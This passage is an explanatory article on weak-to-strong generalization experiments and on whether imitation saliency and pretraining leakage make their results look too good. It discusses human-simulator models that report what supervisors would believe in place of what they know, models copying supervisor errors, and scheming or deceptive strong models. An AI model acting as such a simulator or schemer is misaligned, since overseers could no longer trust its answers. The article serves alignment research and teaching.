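# Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage in weak-to-strong generalization experiments

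## How a weak model is used to train a stronger one

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model, trained on answers from a less capable one, becomes more accurate than the model that supplied the answers. Researchers study it because people may eventually have to supervise AI systems that outperform them, as the less capable model does in these experiments. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) reported the first such experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, run at OpenAI on language models from the GPT-4 family. They also identified two differences between their experiments and human supervision of more capable AI, which they called imitation saliency and pretraining leakage. Either could make the results look better than they should.

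### Judging work that people cannot fully check

Developers build a large language model in stages. The first is pretraining, in which they adjust the network's internal weights by training it on a vast and varied dataset, mostly text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which encodes a great deal of information about the world but continues text in the style of its training data and does not readily follow instructions. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a narrower dataset to fit it to a particular use.

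One common kind of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's responses, and training makes the responses they prefer more likely and the others less likely. This works when the people can tell a good response from a bad one.

Burns and colleagues ask what happens when humans cannot judge a model's work. If a future assistant wrote a million lines of complicated code, human reviewers could not reliably tell whether it did what the user wanted, whether the assistant's answers about it were honest, or whether it was safe to run. Their verdicts would still be used in training, but some would be wrong, and nobody would know which. The worry has become more practical since 2023, because AI agents now do some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites an argument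 by Bowkis and colleagues that such agents can be dangerous on hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgment is flawed and their errors get through.

In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to experiment on. Most earlier work either studied the problem of supervising such a model through theory and toy examples, or studied people supervising the models of the day, where the problem does not arise. Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small model and the superhuman system with a large one.

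Their reason for hoping that the large model would do better than its labels lies in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code should, they argue, already have some internal representation of whether a piece of code follows the user's instructions. If so, the supervisor does not have to teach it anything new about code. The labels only have to indicate which of the many things the model can already work out is the one wanted. The field's word for this is elicitation: getting a model to use knowledge it already has, as opposed to teaching it something new. ("Knowledge" is shorthand here for information that the network has stored and can, with the right training or prompt, put to use.)

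### Three training runs

Each experiment starts with a task for which the researchers have the correct answers. One such task is SciQ, a collection of simple science questions. The researchers turned every multiple-choice question into separate items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and a model labels each item "correct" or "incorrect". They balanced the two classes, so random guessing scores 50%. They then split the training data in half and trained three models.

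1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the first half, with the correct answers. This is the weak supervisor. They ran it on the second half, which it had not seen, and recorded its predictions. These are the weak labels, right on some items and wrong on others.
2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on the second half, using the weak labels in place of the correct answers. This is the strong student.
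3. They fine-tuned a large model of the same size on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, and it stands for what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its training labels.

All three then take the same test, which the researchers mark against the correct answers.

The first step splits the data so that the supervisor does not label its own training examples. If it did, it could partly repeat answers it had memorised, which would make it look more capable than it is. On the language tasks, the weak labels are probabilities, so the student receives the supervisor's confidence as well as its answer.

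The supervisors and students came from one series of base models with the same general architecture and pretraining dataset as GPT-4. The models spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Burns and colleagues use "GPT-2-level" supervisor to mean a small model in this series, not the released GPT-2.

The third run would be impossible in the situation the experiment imitates, because nobody would have correct answers for tasks beyond human judgment. Burns and colleagues used correct answers for measurement. They also checked their scores against these answers many times while developing methods, which risked tuning the methods to the test, so they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of method development.

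In its plain form, which the researchers call naive fine-tuning, the second run rewards the student only for matching the weak labels, so it is surprising that the student outperforms the supervisor. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited training data, this method should produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor, including its errors, but their students made only a few passes over limited data. Theorists were still trying to explain the result in September 2026. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations by whether they assume a student with greater capacity than its teacher, heavier or different constraints on the student during training, or training that stops before the student has absorbed the teacher's mistakes. The paper then examines whether the effect can appear without any of these conditions.

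### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks and model sizes, Burns and colleagues defined a score called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test items right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. In this example, a student at 57% would have a PGR of −0.1.

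Because PGR is a ratio, it can rise without any improvement in the student. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is 0.5. With a ceiling of 80% and the other scores unchanged, it is 0.75. When the ceiling is only two points above the supervisor, a one-point change in the student's score changes PGR by 0.5, so the measure is most useful when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is wide. A high PGR also does not mean few errors, since a student scoring 75% gets a quarter of the items wrong even when its PGR is 0.75.

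### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task, and the results differ a good deal between them.

The first was a set of 22 standard language datasets, covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar topics. With plain fine-tuning, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest supervisors. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. These figures are medians across the datasets, and results on individual datasets vary widely.

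Results on chess puzzles, where the model receives the moves that led to a position and has to produce the best next move, were more mixed. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks. Bootstrapping improved the chess results. In this procedure, the small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next, and so on up to the largest. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and did nothing for the third task.

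The third task was reward modeling for ChatGPT. A reward model is the part of RLHF that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and developers then train the assistant to score well with it. On this task, plain fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute. This poor result deserves extra weight because reward modeling is the closest of the three tasks to how developers align models in practice. Burns and colleagues took it as evidence that plain RLHF will probably scale badly to superhuman models without further work.

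Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, suggested that reward modeling may go so much worse because base models don't represent the comparison task saliently. A concept is salient in a model when the model represents it strongly enough that it needs little training to act on it. One rough test is whether a plain prompt gets the model to do the task. Another uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations while leaving the model unchanged. If such a simple classifier can identify the right answer, the model must already represent it in an accessible form.

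On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct answers on the base model reached 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct answers. When the team fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe with correct answers, the probe reached 78%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answer easier to find inside the model, which gives some support to the idea that weak labels elicit knowledge as well as pass on mistakes.

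The team also tried to raise saliency directly in the reward modeling task. Before the student saw any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including both good and bad responses but not the human ratings. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. On the language tasks, their main improvement was the confidence loss, an added training term that rewards the student for keeping its own predictions when they contradict the weak labels.

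These figures are now three years old, but researchers still use the setup and still report a gap. *Trust Functions* (June 2026) describes a persistent difference between students trained with weak supervision and models trained on correct labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports nearly closing the gap on one pair of small open models. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine AI agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the same problem and reached 0.97 after five days. Their best method also carried over to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47). The project's technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also describes a trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, where the gain was half a point, within the noise.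 This suggests that a near-perfect PGR on one pair of models can be a poor predictor of results on another.

### Two differences the authors named

Burns and colleagues describe two weak points in their analogy, which they call "disanalogies", in the methods section before presenting any results, and they return to them at greater length in the discussion. They say their setup removes one of the main disanalogies in earlier work but not others.

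The first difference between these experiments and the supervision of future models is imitation saliency, or how easily the student can imitate its supervisor. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if developers go on training them on human data. Training such a model on human labels might therefore teach it to predict its supervisor's answer instead of answering the intended question. Alignment theorists call this a human simulator, a model that reports what a human would believe instead of what it knows itself. Today's students were not pretrained to predict the answers of small language models, and they may lack the internal features for doing it. Copying the supervisor may thus be easier to avoid in the experiments than it will be later. Burns and colleagues add that weak models may also make different kinds of errors from the ones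 people will make. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's public announcement of the work, repeats the warning that future models may find human errors easier to imitate than today's students find the errors of weak models.

The second is pretraining leakage. Pretraining text already contains people performing many of the tasks at a human level, if only indirectly. For instance, GPT-4's pretraining data very likely includes simple science questions much like those in SciQ in some form, such as forum discussions. A student may therefore have seen good answers to the task before it saw any weak labels, which could make its ability artificially easy to elicit. By contrast, there may be no text that demonstrates superhuman performance. A superhuman model's knowledge might be latent, meaning that it was never stated or demonstrated in the model's data, for example because the model acquired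 it through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues expect latent knowledge to be harder to elicit, though they offer this as an intuition.

The two concerns are easy to confuse because both would raise PGR in today's experiments. Imitation saliency concerns how easily the student learns the supervisor's answer, while pretraining leakage concerns how easily it finds the correct one. In the worked example, either could leave a future student closer to its supervisor's 60% than to the 75% that today's student reaches. Burns and colleagues listed fixing both among the main tasks for follow-up work. To check whether the differences matter much in practice, they also proposed having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models and seeing whether the results look similar.

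## The case that the experiments overstate what human supervision can achieve

People who think weak-to-strong results look too good rely on an argument published two years before the experiments, in Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021). *Eliciting latent knowledge* asks how developers could train a model to report facts that it uses to make predictions but that people cannot observe. It explains why training on human answers might instead produce a model that repeats what people believe.

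### Two models that fit the same labels

Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One component, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Under some plans, the camera would still show a diamond only because someone had tampered with it. A predictor that predicts this footage correctly must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The developers therefore add another component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence and hope that its answers stay correct in cases that people cannot judge.

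Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and reports that. Both give correct answers in easy cases. But if a thief has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

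Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. It predicts people's answers, so it matches the labels even when they are wrong, while a direct translator fails to match the wrong ones. Weak-to-strong experiments contain many such mistakes. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and labels 10,000 items, a student that always gave the correct answer would contradict 4,000 labels, and a perfect imitator would contradict none. Christiano and colleagues had far cleaner data in mind. They estimate that if a direct translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, training can tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000.

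Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would fit the data equally well, and nobody could tell in advance which one training would find. AI assistants could help the labellers judge harder cases, but a reporter could simulate the assisted labellers too, and it would still be wrong about anything beyond their understanding. Christiano and colleagues considered this tie between the reporters a more fundamental obstacle than label errors. They suggested remedies for the errors, such as an AI critic that points out how a labeller may be wrong, or a closer check of the few examples that influence the reporter most. These remedies suit data in which errors are rare, unlike weak labels.

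This shows that a human simulator could emerge, but not that one probably will. Christiano and colleagues deliberately work with worst cases, so they reject a training method once they can describe a coherent situation in which it would fail, however unlikely. Predicting the outcome of ordinary training also requires a reason to think that the human simulator is easy to learn.

### Why people should be easier to imitate than small models

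Christiano had offered such a reason earlier in 2021, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. An AI that has to predict people to do its job already contains machinery that it can reuse to predict its labellers, whereas honest answers may require new machinery to translate its internal representations into language. The discussion of a related essay of his, *A problem and three ideas*, suggests that training may favour reusing the existing predictor of humans because this is more efficient than building a translator.

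Models may become more prone to imitation as they grow. A human simulator only has to capture how people reason, which doesn't get more complicated as the AI gets larger. A direct translator has to connect the AI's concepts to human ones, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit on how complicated that connection could get. They imagine an AI that represents a room in terms of low-level physics and is asked how many people are in it. They concede that this example isn't realistic, but expect other mismatches between AI and human concepts to cause the same trouble.

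Pretraining on human text also trains language models to reproduce human mistakes, because it rewards them for predicting what a person wrote, whether or not it was true. The student models in the 2023 experiments had no comparable training on small models' output, so they could learn their supervisors' errors only from the weak labels.

Consistent with this account, Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less often with their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn those errors. The researchers infer that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of other, smaller models, at least with limited data. An optimist could take the trend as good news about scale. On the pessimistic view, the trend could reverse with human supervisors, because larger language models are better at predicting people.

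### A learner that can represent its teacher

A more abstract version of the argument appeared on the forum LessWrong in November 2025, in an essay also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*. It considers an idealised Bayesian student, which assigns each hypothesis a starting probability and then adjusts that probability according to how well the hypothesis predicts the data. If one hypothesis is an accurate model of the teacher, enough labels from the teacher will make that hypothesis dominate. The student will then predict the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones.

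Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose a student can already work out the correct answers and has two hypotheses about the weak labels. Under the truth hypothesis, each label is the correct answer with probability 60%. Under the imitation hypothesis, the student predicts each label from a detailed model of the supervisor and is right 90% of the time. Assume that both percentages are accurate and that the student starts out treating the truth hypothesis as a million times more probable. The average gain of the imitation hypothesis per label, measured in natural logarithms, is

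(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) − (0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.35

The head start is ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8, so about 40 labels erase it. If the student has only a crude model of its supervisor, one that predicts 62% of the labels, the gain per label drops to about 0.009, and erasing the same head start takes roughly 1,500 labels. On this account, today's students are slow to imitate because their models of the supervisor are crude, and a student with a good model of people would need far fewer labels to start imitating them.

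The argument requires enough data, and the teacher must be among the student's hypotheses. The experiments already show some of the predicted effect of more data. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, Burns and colleagues found that accuracy on the reward modeling task rose early in training and then fell, well before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best point, which they could identify only by checking against correct answers, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on that task and by 15 points on the language tasks compared with the end of training. They also measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test items on which the two give the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Students trained by plain fine-tuning often agreed noticeably more than that,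 so they were copying some of the supervisor's errors.

The other assumption is weaker than it looks, as the LessWrong essay shows with a coin example. Imagine a weak model that is undecided between two hypotheses, "always heads" and "always tails". If researchers sample its labels one flip at a time, they get a random mixture of heads and tails. A stronger model may contain both hypotheses and many others but none that describes a fair coin, in which case it cannot imitate the labels exactly. Exact imitation is therefore guaranteed only if the student is much stronger than its teacher. A reader objected that the weak model would give all heads or all tails if it produced a whole sequence. That objection is reasonable for sequences, but the supervisor in the classification experiments labels each item separately.

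In mathematical work on weak-to-strong training, the result also depends on what the student can fit. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a bound that formalizes the intuition that a student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Roughly, a student that treats similar items alike cannot copy a mistake on one item without also getting wrong some similar items that the teacher labelled correctly. They give evidence that the required conditions hold in practice. Pessimists accept this but expect the conditions to fail later, because a student that can tell which questions people tend to get wrong can reproduce those errors without getting similar questions wrong.

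Two other analyses tie the student's improvement to its failure to match the teacher. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) finds that the gain scales with the disagreement between student and teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result under looser assumptions, and adds that improvement is more likely when the student approximates the teacher's "posterior mean", roughly an average over the teachers that training could have produced. It also shows that, for one type of training loss, making the student larger can ensure that it converges on this average, so a very capable student need not end up copying its particular teacher. This qualifies the Bayesian argument, but it is less reassuring about human supervision, because averaging removes errors that vary from one teacher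 to another and keeps a misconception that nearly everyone shares.

The LessWrong essay concludes that weak-to-strong generalization must break down once the gap is large enough, but its author does not know how soon. The essay proposes updating less on the teacher's labels and capping their total influence, so that unlimited labels no longer lead to imitation, but its author does not expect this to make superhuman performance any more likely.

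### Knowledge with no human demonstrations behind it

A student that avoids copying its supervisor still has to find the correct answer. According to the leakage argument, today's students find it easily because they have seen people give it in pretraining. Christiano anticipated this argument in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), where he proposed fine-tuning a language model to answer English questions about French sentences. Trainers would reward accurate answers about, for instance, grammar and word meanings, then test whether the model also answered accurately about tone, which they had not taught it to judge.

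Christiano's biggest worry about running this experiment on language models was that honest answers about French, unlike convincing falsehoods, closely resemble text in the pretraining data. The model might therefore learn to be honest about French for a reason that would not apply to tasks no human understands. He still thought the experiment was worth running and put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

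*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) uses a simplified mathematical model to show how a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and draw the hard ones, which the teacher cannot capture, from its own broader pretraining. The result does not establish what in pretraining produces the hard features. If they come from human examples of the task, the method may not carry over to abilities that no human has demonstrated.

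In the 2023 experiments, the largest models often needed very little help. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning on correct labels with a prompt containing five correctly labelled examples. Prompting did poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models it matched fine-tuning on many tasks. A model that needs only five examples could evidently almost do the task already. The researchers conjecture that leakage helps prompting even more than fine-tuning. They also acknowledge possible leakage in one of their methods for improving results, which trained the student on ChatGPT conversations before the weak labels. Some of the responses in those conversations may have come from humans or stronger models, so the student could have learned good answers from them.

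Latent knowledge might be much less accessible. A model can gain it through reinforcement learning, where training strengthens the actions that succeed, or through self-supervised learning, where the model predicts missing or future parts of its data. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version might cost much less than training a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.

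If a model's knowledge exists only in the computations it uses to choose actions, weak labels have to teach it how to turn that knowledge into answers, not just elicit answers it can already give. Flawed labels could then teach it to translate that knowledge incorrectly.

The LessWrong essay concludes from this that weak-to-strong training should reach roughly the best performance found in the pretraining data, which in many domains is that of top human experts. The one exception it allows is that the architecture of language models may contribute useful tendencies beyond what the data supplied, since these models can usefully answer questions that nobody has asked before. An early image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues also suggests that a student can improve on its supervisor without having seen the task's labels in pretraining.

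### Why both differences should raise PGR

The case is simplest for imitation saliency. In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. On a test of 1,000 items with two possible answers, the supervisor gets 400 wrong. If the student corrects 180 of those errors, copies the other 220, and matches the supervisor on 570 of the 600 items the supervisor got right, it gets 750 correct answers and a PGR of 0.5. A student that imitates more readily might correct only 80 errors and match the supervisor on 590 of its right answers, which would give a score of 67% and a PGR of 0.23. The supervisor's score stays the same, and so does the ceiling, because the ceiling model never trains on weak labels.

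The effect of leakage is less straightforward, because earlier exposure to a task can also help the ceiling model. If removing leakage lowered the student to 70% and the ceiling to 80%, PGR would still be 0.5. A pessimist who predicts a lower PGR has to assume that correct labels can largely replace what pretraining supplied and that weak labels cannot. With the student at 66% and the ceiling at 88%, for example, PGR would be 0.21. The assumption is plausible, because correct labels can teach a model a new task as well as elicit what it already knows, but it needs testing.

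### What a corrected experiment should show

If the pessimists are right about imitation, PGR should fall sharply once students have a good model of their supervisor, or once the supervisor's errors are easy to learn. More of the student's errors should match the supervisor's, longer training on weak labels should make this worse, and scale should stop helping. In response to the 2023 paper, a commenter on the Alignment Forum predicted that if the supervisor errs systematically and only the student's own tendencies correct those errors, a student that is better at learning the supervisor's behaviour will do worse. The commenter added that performance might recover if the student also learned how far the supervisor wanted it to rely on its own judgment.

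If leakage is removed, so that the student's knowledge comes without human demonstrations, the student should do well when trained on correct labels and much less well when trained on weak ones, even if it does not copy the supervisor's particular mistakes. If the conjecture about prompts is right, performance should drop more with prompting than with fine-tuning.

Games offer one way to run such a test. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano suggested training a model to play StarCraft without any pretraining text about the game, then teaching it to explain to a person what is happening in the game. The model would know things that it had never seen anyone describe. If weak labels still produced accurate answers, and larger models needed no more help than smaller ones, the leakage argument would be much weaker.

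## The case that the experiments remain informative

Defenders of weak-to-strong experiments mostly accept that future students will differ from today's in both ways, but disagree about how much this matters. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2023 paper, explained its purpose soon afterwards in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Developers want a strong model to perform as it would if they could train it on correct answers. For example, to make a model truthful about questions that nobody can settle, they would train it on questions that people can answer at least imperfectly, and hope that it extends the concept of truth to the rest.

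On this view, the student is meant to be capable of the task already, so the supervisor doesn't need to teach it. Evidence that today's students learned their tasks in pretraining therefore does not by itself discredit the results.

### Choosing among things a model already knows

An invented example shows why poor labels might be enough. Suppose a student already has 1,000 unrelated rules for sorting items into two equal groups, and one of them is correct. A supervisor labels 1,000 items and gets 600 right. The correct rule will match those 600 labels. Each of the other rules will match about 500, and even the best of them is unlikely to match more than about 560. The labels therefore pick out the correct rule, although 400 of them are wrong.

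The elicitation argument fails if one of the rules accurately predicts the supervisor, because that rule will match more of the labels than the correct rule does. The argument therefore answers the concern about leakage better than the concern about imitation. Even on leakage it is incomplete, because it assumes that the correct rule is already among the 1,000. *A Statistical Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that weak feedback can bring out a pretrained model's latent knowledge, but not that human labels on real tasks will do so.

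Defenders can also argue that the student may not need to be vastly better than its supervisor. The Bayesian argument for imitation is strongest when the gap between the two is very large. Burns and colleagues aim only to align the first models that can automate alignment research, and then have those models work out how to align stronger ones. They assume this might require bridging at most four orders of magnitude of effective compute, and their experiments covered about seven.

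Leike suggests how the four might be covered. Plain weak-to-strong training might supply one, and another one or two might come from judging work being easier than producing it. Scalable oversight, which means improving the supervision itself, for instance by giving human judges AI assistants, would have to cover the rest. He calls the figure of four a rough educated guess and warns that the real gap could be larger, because a model that outperforms researchers at every relevant task will probably be far ahead of them at some. Compute is also a poor guide to how well a model can imitate people, since a model only slightly more capable than people may already predict them very well.

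### Concepts that future models will also have read about

Burns and colleagues would like to elicit from a superhuman model the ability to tell whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether behaviour faithfully follows a user's instruction, and whether code is safe to run. People have written about all of these at length, so a future model pretrained on human text will have been exposed to the concepts, as today's models have. In this respect leakage makes the experiments more realistic, and a test that removed every human example of honesty would be a worse analogy for supervising such a model.

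Their plan for alignment needs more than this, however. In an appendix, they assume the future model will have some concept, such as honesty, that it extends to new cases in the way people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. They also assume this concept will be natural enough to the model for training to elicit it. They don't take either assumption for granted, and they say researchers should test both or work to make them true.

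Burns and Leike returned to the idea with Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which describes a method that uses no outside labels. The model labels the examples itself, and a search procedure then looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The labels must also follow simple rules, such as that two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be right. The method avoids the imitation problem because there is no supervisor to imitate, but it relies entirely on what the model already represents.

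The results support the claim that models hold some human concepts in a usable form. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fine-tuning on the model's own labels gave 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for correct labels. When the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, it gave 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for labels from human annotators. The team also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

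One task, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written, came closer to the superhuman case. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, whereas the model reached about 80%, the same as when it was trained on correct labels. Elicitation can therefore exceed the accuracy of human judges. But blogs by men and women are common on the web, and people can understand everything the task involves. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the Llama models' pretraining data for leakage, although they are certain that the data for the Claude assistant was not in that model's pretraining.

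The team invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A few labels from a person with that preference would have helped. Labels can therefore matter even when a model has all the relevant concepts, because someone has to indicate which one to use.

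### Applying a human concept beyond human understanding

A model may have a concept and still be unable to apply it to every case. Suppose developers ask a model whether a very long program contains a backdoor. The model needs the concept of a backdoor, which it gets from pretraining, and it needs to understand the program, which it may have learned to do through reinforcement learning. It must also apply the concept to the program, and human text contains no examples of this for programs that no human can follow.

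A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of the 2023 paper gave a reason for optimism. Developers can train a model to follow many kinds of instructions on tasks that people can judge. The obvious thing for the model to learn is to do whatever the instruction says. Unless the model was already deceptive, it would be bizarre for it to learn to follow instructions except when a task needs superhuman intelligence.

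This reply leaves out a less bizarre alternative, the human simulator, which would do whatever a human judge would accept as following the instruction. The commenter also doubted the experiments, arguing that people who had to choose between two actions they did not understand would choose almost at random, and that developers would do better to state the goal in words than to train on those choices. Someone could therefore accept the argument about human concepts and still think that weak labels are a bad way to elicit them.

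There is experimental evidence that training can find the wrong concept even when the model holds the right one. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features, not only knowledge, can satisfy the consistency conditions of one leading method for finding what a model knows. In its experiments, such methods sometimes found another prominent feature instead of knowledge. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a broader set of methods, including some that train on easy cases and are meant to generalize to hard ones. When two classifications were possible, most methods found the more salient one even if the prompt clearly asked for the other. On a dataset of political claims, for example, political leaning was more salient than the concept the prompt specified.

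None of these methods was reliable across the problems that Canavan and colleagues studied. They did not test weak-to-strong methods, although they note that those methods use confidence terms similar to those in some techniques they tested. This implies that the argument about human concepts needs honesty to be more salient than its rivals, and "what people would believe" could be a strong rival in a model trained on human text.

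The concern about work beyond human understanding has become more concrete as AI systems take on research. In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that aligning models whose actions people no longer understand was still unsolved. He reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", where success depends on judgment and is difficult to check, despite much work on them in 2025. Jacob Pfau replied, in a comment also posted under *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, that models now learn good judgment partly because human data connects it to work that people can verify, as when mathematicians explain their proofs in ordinary language. Pfau expects this connection to weaken as models move past what people can do, so human preference ratings will shape more of the model's judgment. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) likewise treats generalization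 as a leading candidate for training agents on hard fuzzy tasks, but one that faces new challenges there.

*Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, by Ansh, suggests making the problem easier by training models on difficult fields that people can judge well. For example, designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as alignment research, but people have made more progress on it. A model trained there with good labels would have to generalize to a new field rather than from easy work to hard work. Ansh thinks this is likely to be easier but far from guaranteed, and expects that developers will eventually need generalization to harder work too. The proposal lowers the demands on weak labels but doesn't show that they would be good enough.

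### Improving the analogy step by step

Even if today's scores are too high, the experiments could help researchers find good methods. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, a forum post from January 2025, suggests treating the setup as a model of the supervision problem, to be used for developing methods that solve it. A simplified model can be useful despite its inaccuracies, as long as researchers know which results depend on the simplifications.

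Burns and colleagues call a setup analogous if its results don't depend on assumptions that will break down later. To check this, they recommend that researchers write down the assumptions behind a result, then vary them and see whether the result changes. They also recommend avoiding methods that depend on features of today's models, and updating the setup as researchers learn how future models will work. The original experiments suit this approach because they need no human participants and work with any pair of models and any task with known answers.

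The team concentrated on fine-tuning because they thought it more likely to keep working for superhuman models. A prompt with a few examples encourages a model to continue the text as a person might, while they argue that fine-tuning encourages it to output what it knows, however it came to know it. Other researchers have changed the tasks. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (2025) points to important differences between earlier experiments and real alignment, and applies the setup to the three areas in its title.

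This programme's success depends partly on whether the differences affect all methods equally. Suppose method A has a PGR of 0.5 and method B has 0.7, and a more realistic setup would lower both by 0.2. The absolute scores would be misleading, but researchers would still choose the better method. If B worked mainly because of leakage and fell to 0.2, while A fell only to 0.4, they would choose the wrong one. Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, which would be an effect of this kind. Correct rankings matter more now that AI agents search for methods. Leike counts weak-to-strong generalization among the areas where PGR makes progress measurable, and therefore open to automation.

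Ansh considers the experiments a fair way to compare weak-to-strong methods with scalable oversight, provided the strong model is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). Ansh did not see how to gain much confidence that weak-to-strong methods would work on a scheming model. Burns and colleagues also assume that the base model is not deceptive.

Leike has always had reservations about the approach. He dislikes the "leap of faith" of trusting generalization on tasks that nobody can check, since a superhuman model should be able to recognise when people are taking it. He prefers to combine weak-to-strong training with other methods, for instance by using it to check a model trained with scalable oversight. Burns and colleagues call their results highly encouraging, although they named both differences themselves. Some of the effort to fix the setup has come from outside the original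 team. The LessWrong essay from November 2025 reports that one of the paper's authors had not been working on the approach because it sometimes fails.

### Where the two views part

Both sides can agree that pretraining gives students useful knowledge and that students sometimes copy their supervisors. They disagree on four points that experiments can address.

1. **How far easy imitation removes the gain.** Pessimists expect most of the improvement to disappear once a student can predict its supervisor well. It could survive if the correct concept remains more salient than the supervisor's opinion, or if a change to the training keeps the student from copying.
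2. **Whether weak models err as people do.** Small models make mistakes partly because they lack capacity. People also share misconceptions and can be misled by a persuasive answer. If a strong student finds human mistakes easier to learn, results with small supervisors will carry over poorly.
3. **Whether the student must have met the task before.** Defenders need weak labels to elicit knowledge that a model acquired without human demonstrations, or at least to extend a familiar concept to unfamiliar work. Pessimists expect performance to stay close to the best human examples in the pretraining data.
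4. **Whether the proposed corrections are independent of leakage.** The confidence loss depends on the student's own predictions. If these are good only because the student has seen people do the task, the correction will fail where such examples are missing. The same doubt applies to the methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found in 2026.

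## What happens when the supervisor's errors are easy to learn

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 of them right. If its 300 errors fall at random, nothing about a question shows whether its label is wrong. A student could memorise the wrong labels it has seen, but that would not help it predict the label of a new question. Its best prediction is the correct answer, which matches the label 70% of the time. Random errors also average out. If the questions came in groups of 100 similar ones with the same answer, each group would have about 30 wrong labels, and a student that learned one answer per group would get almost every question right.

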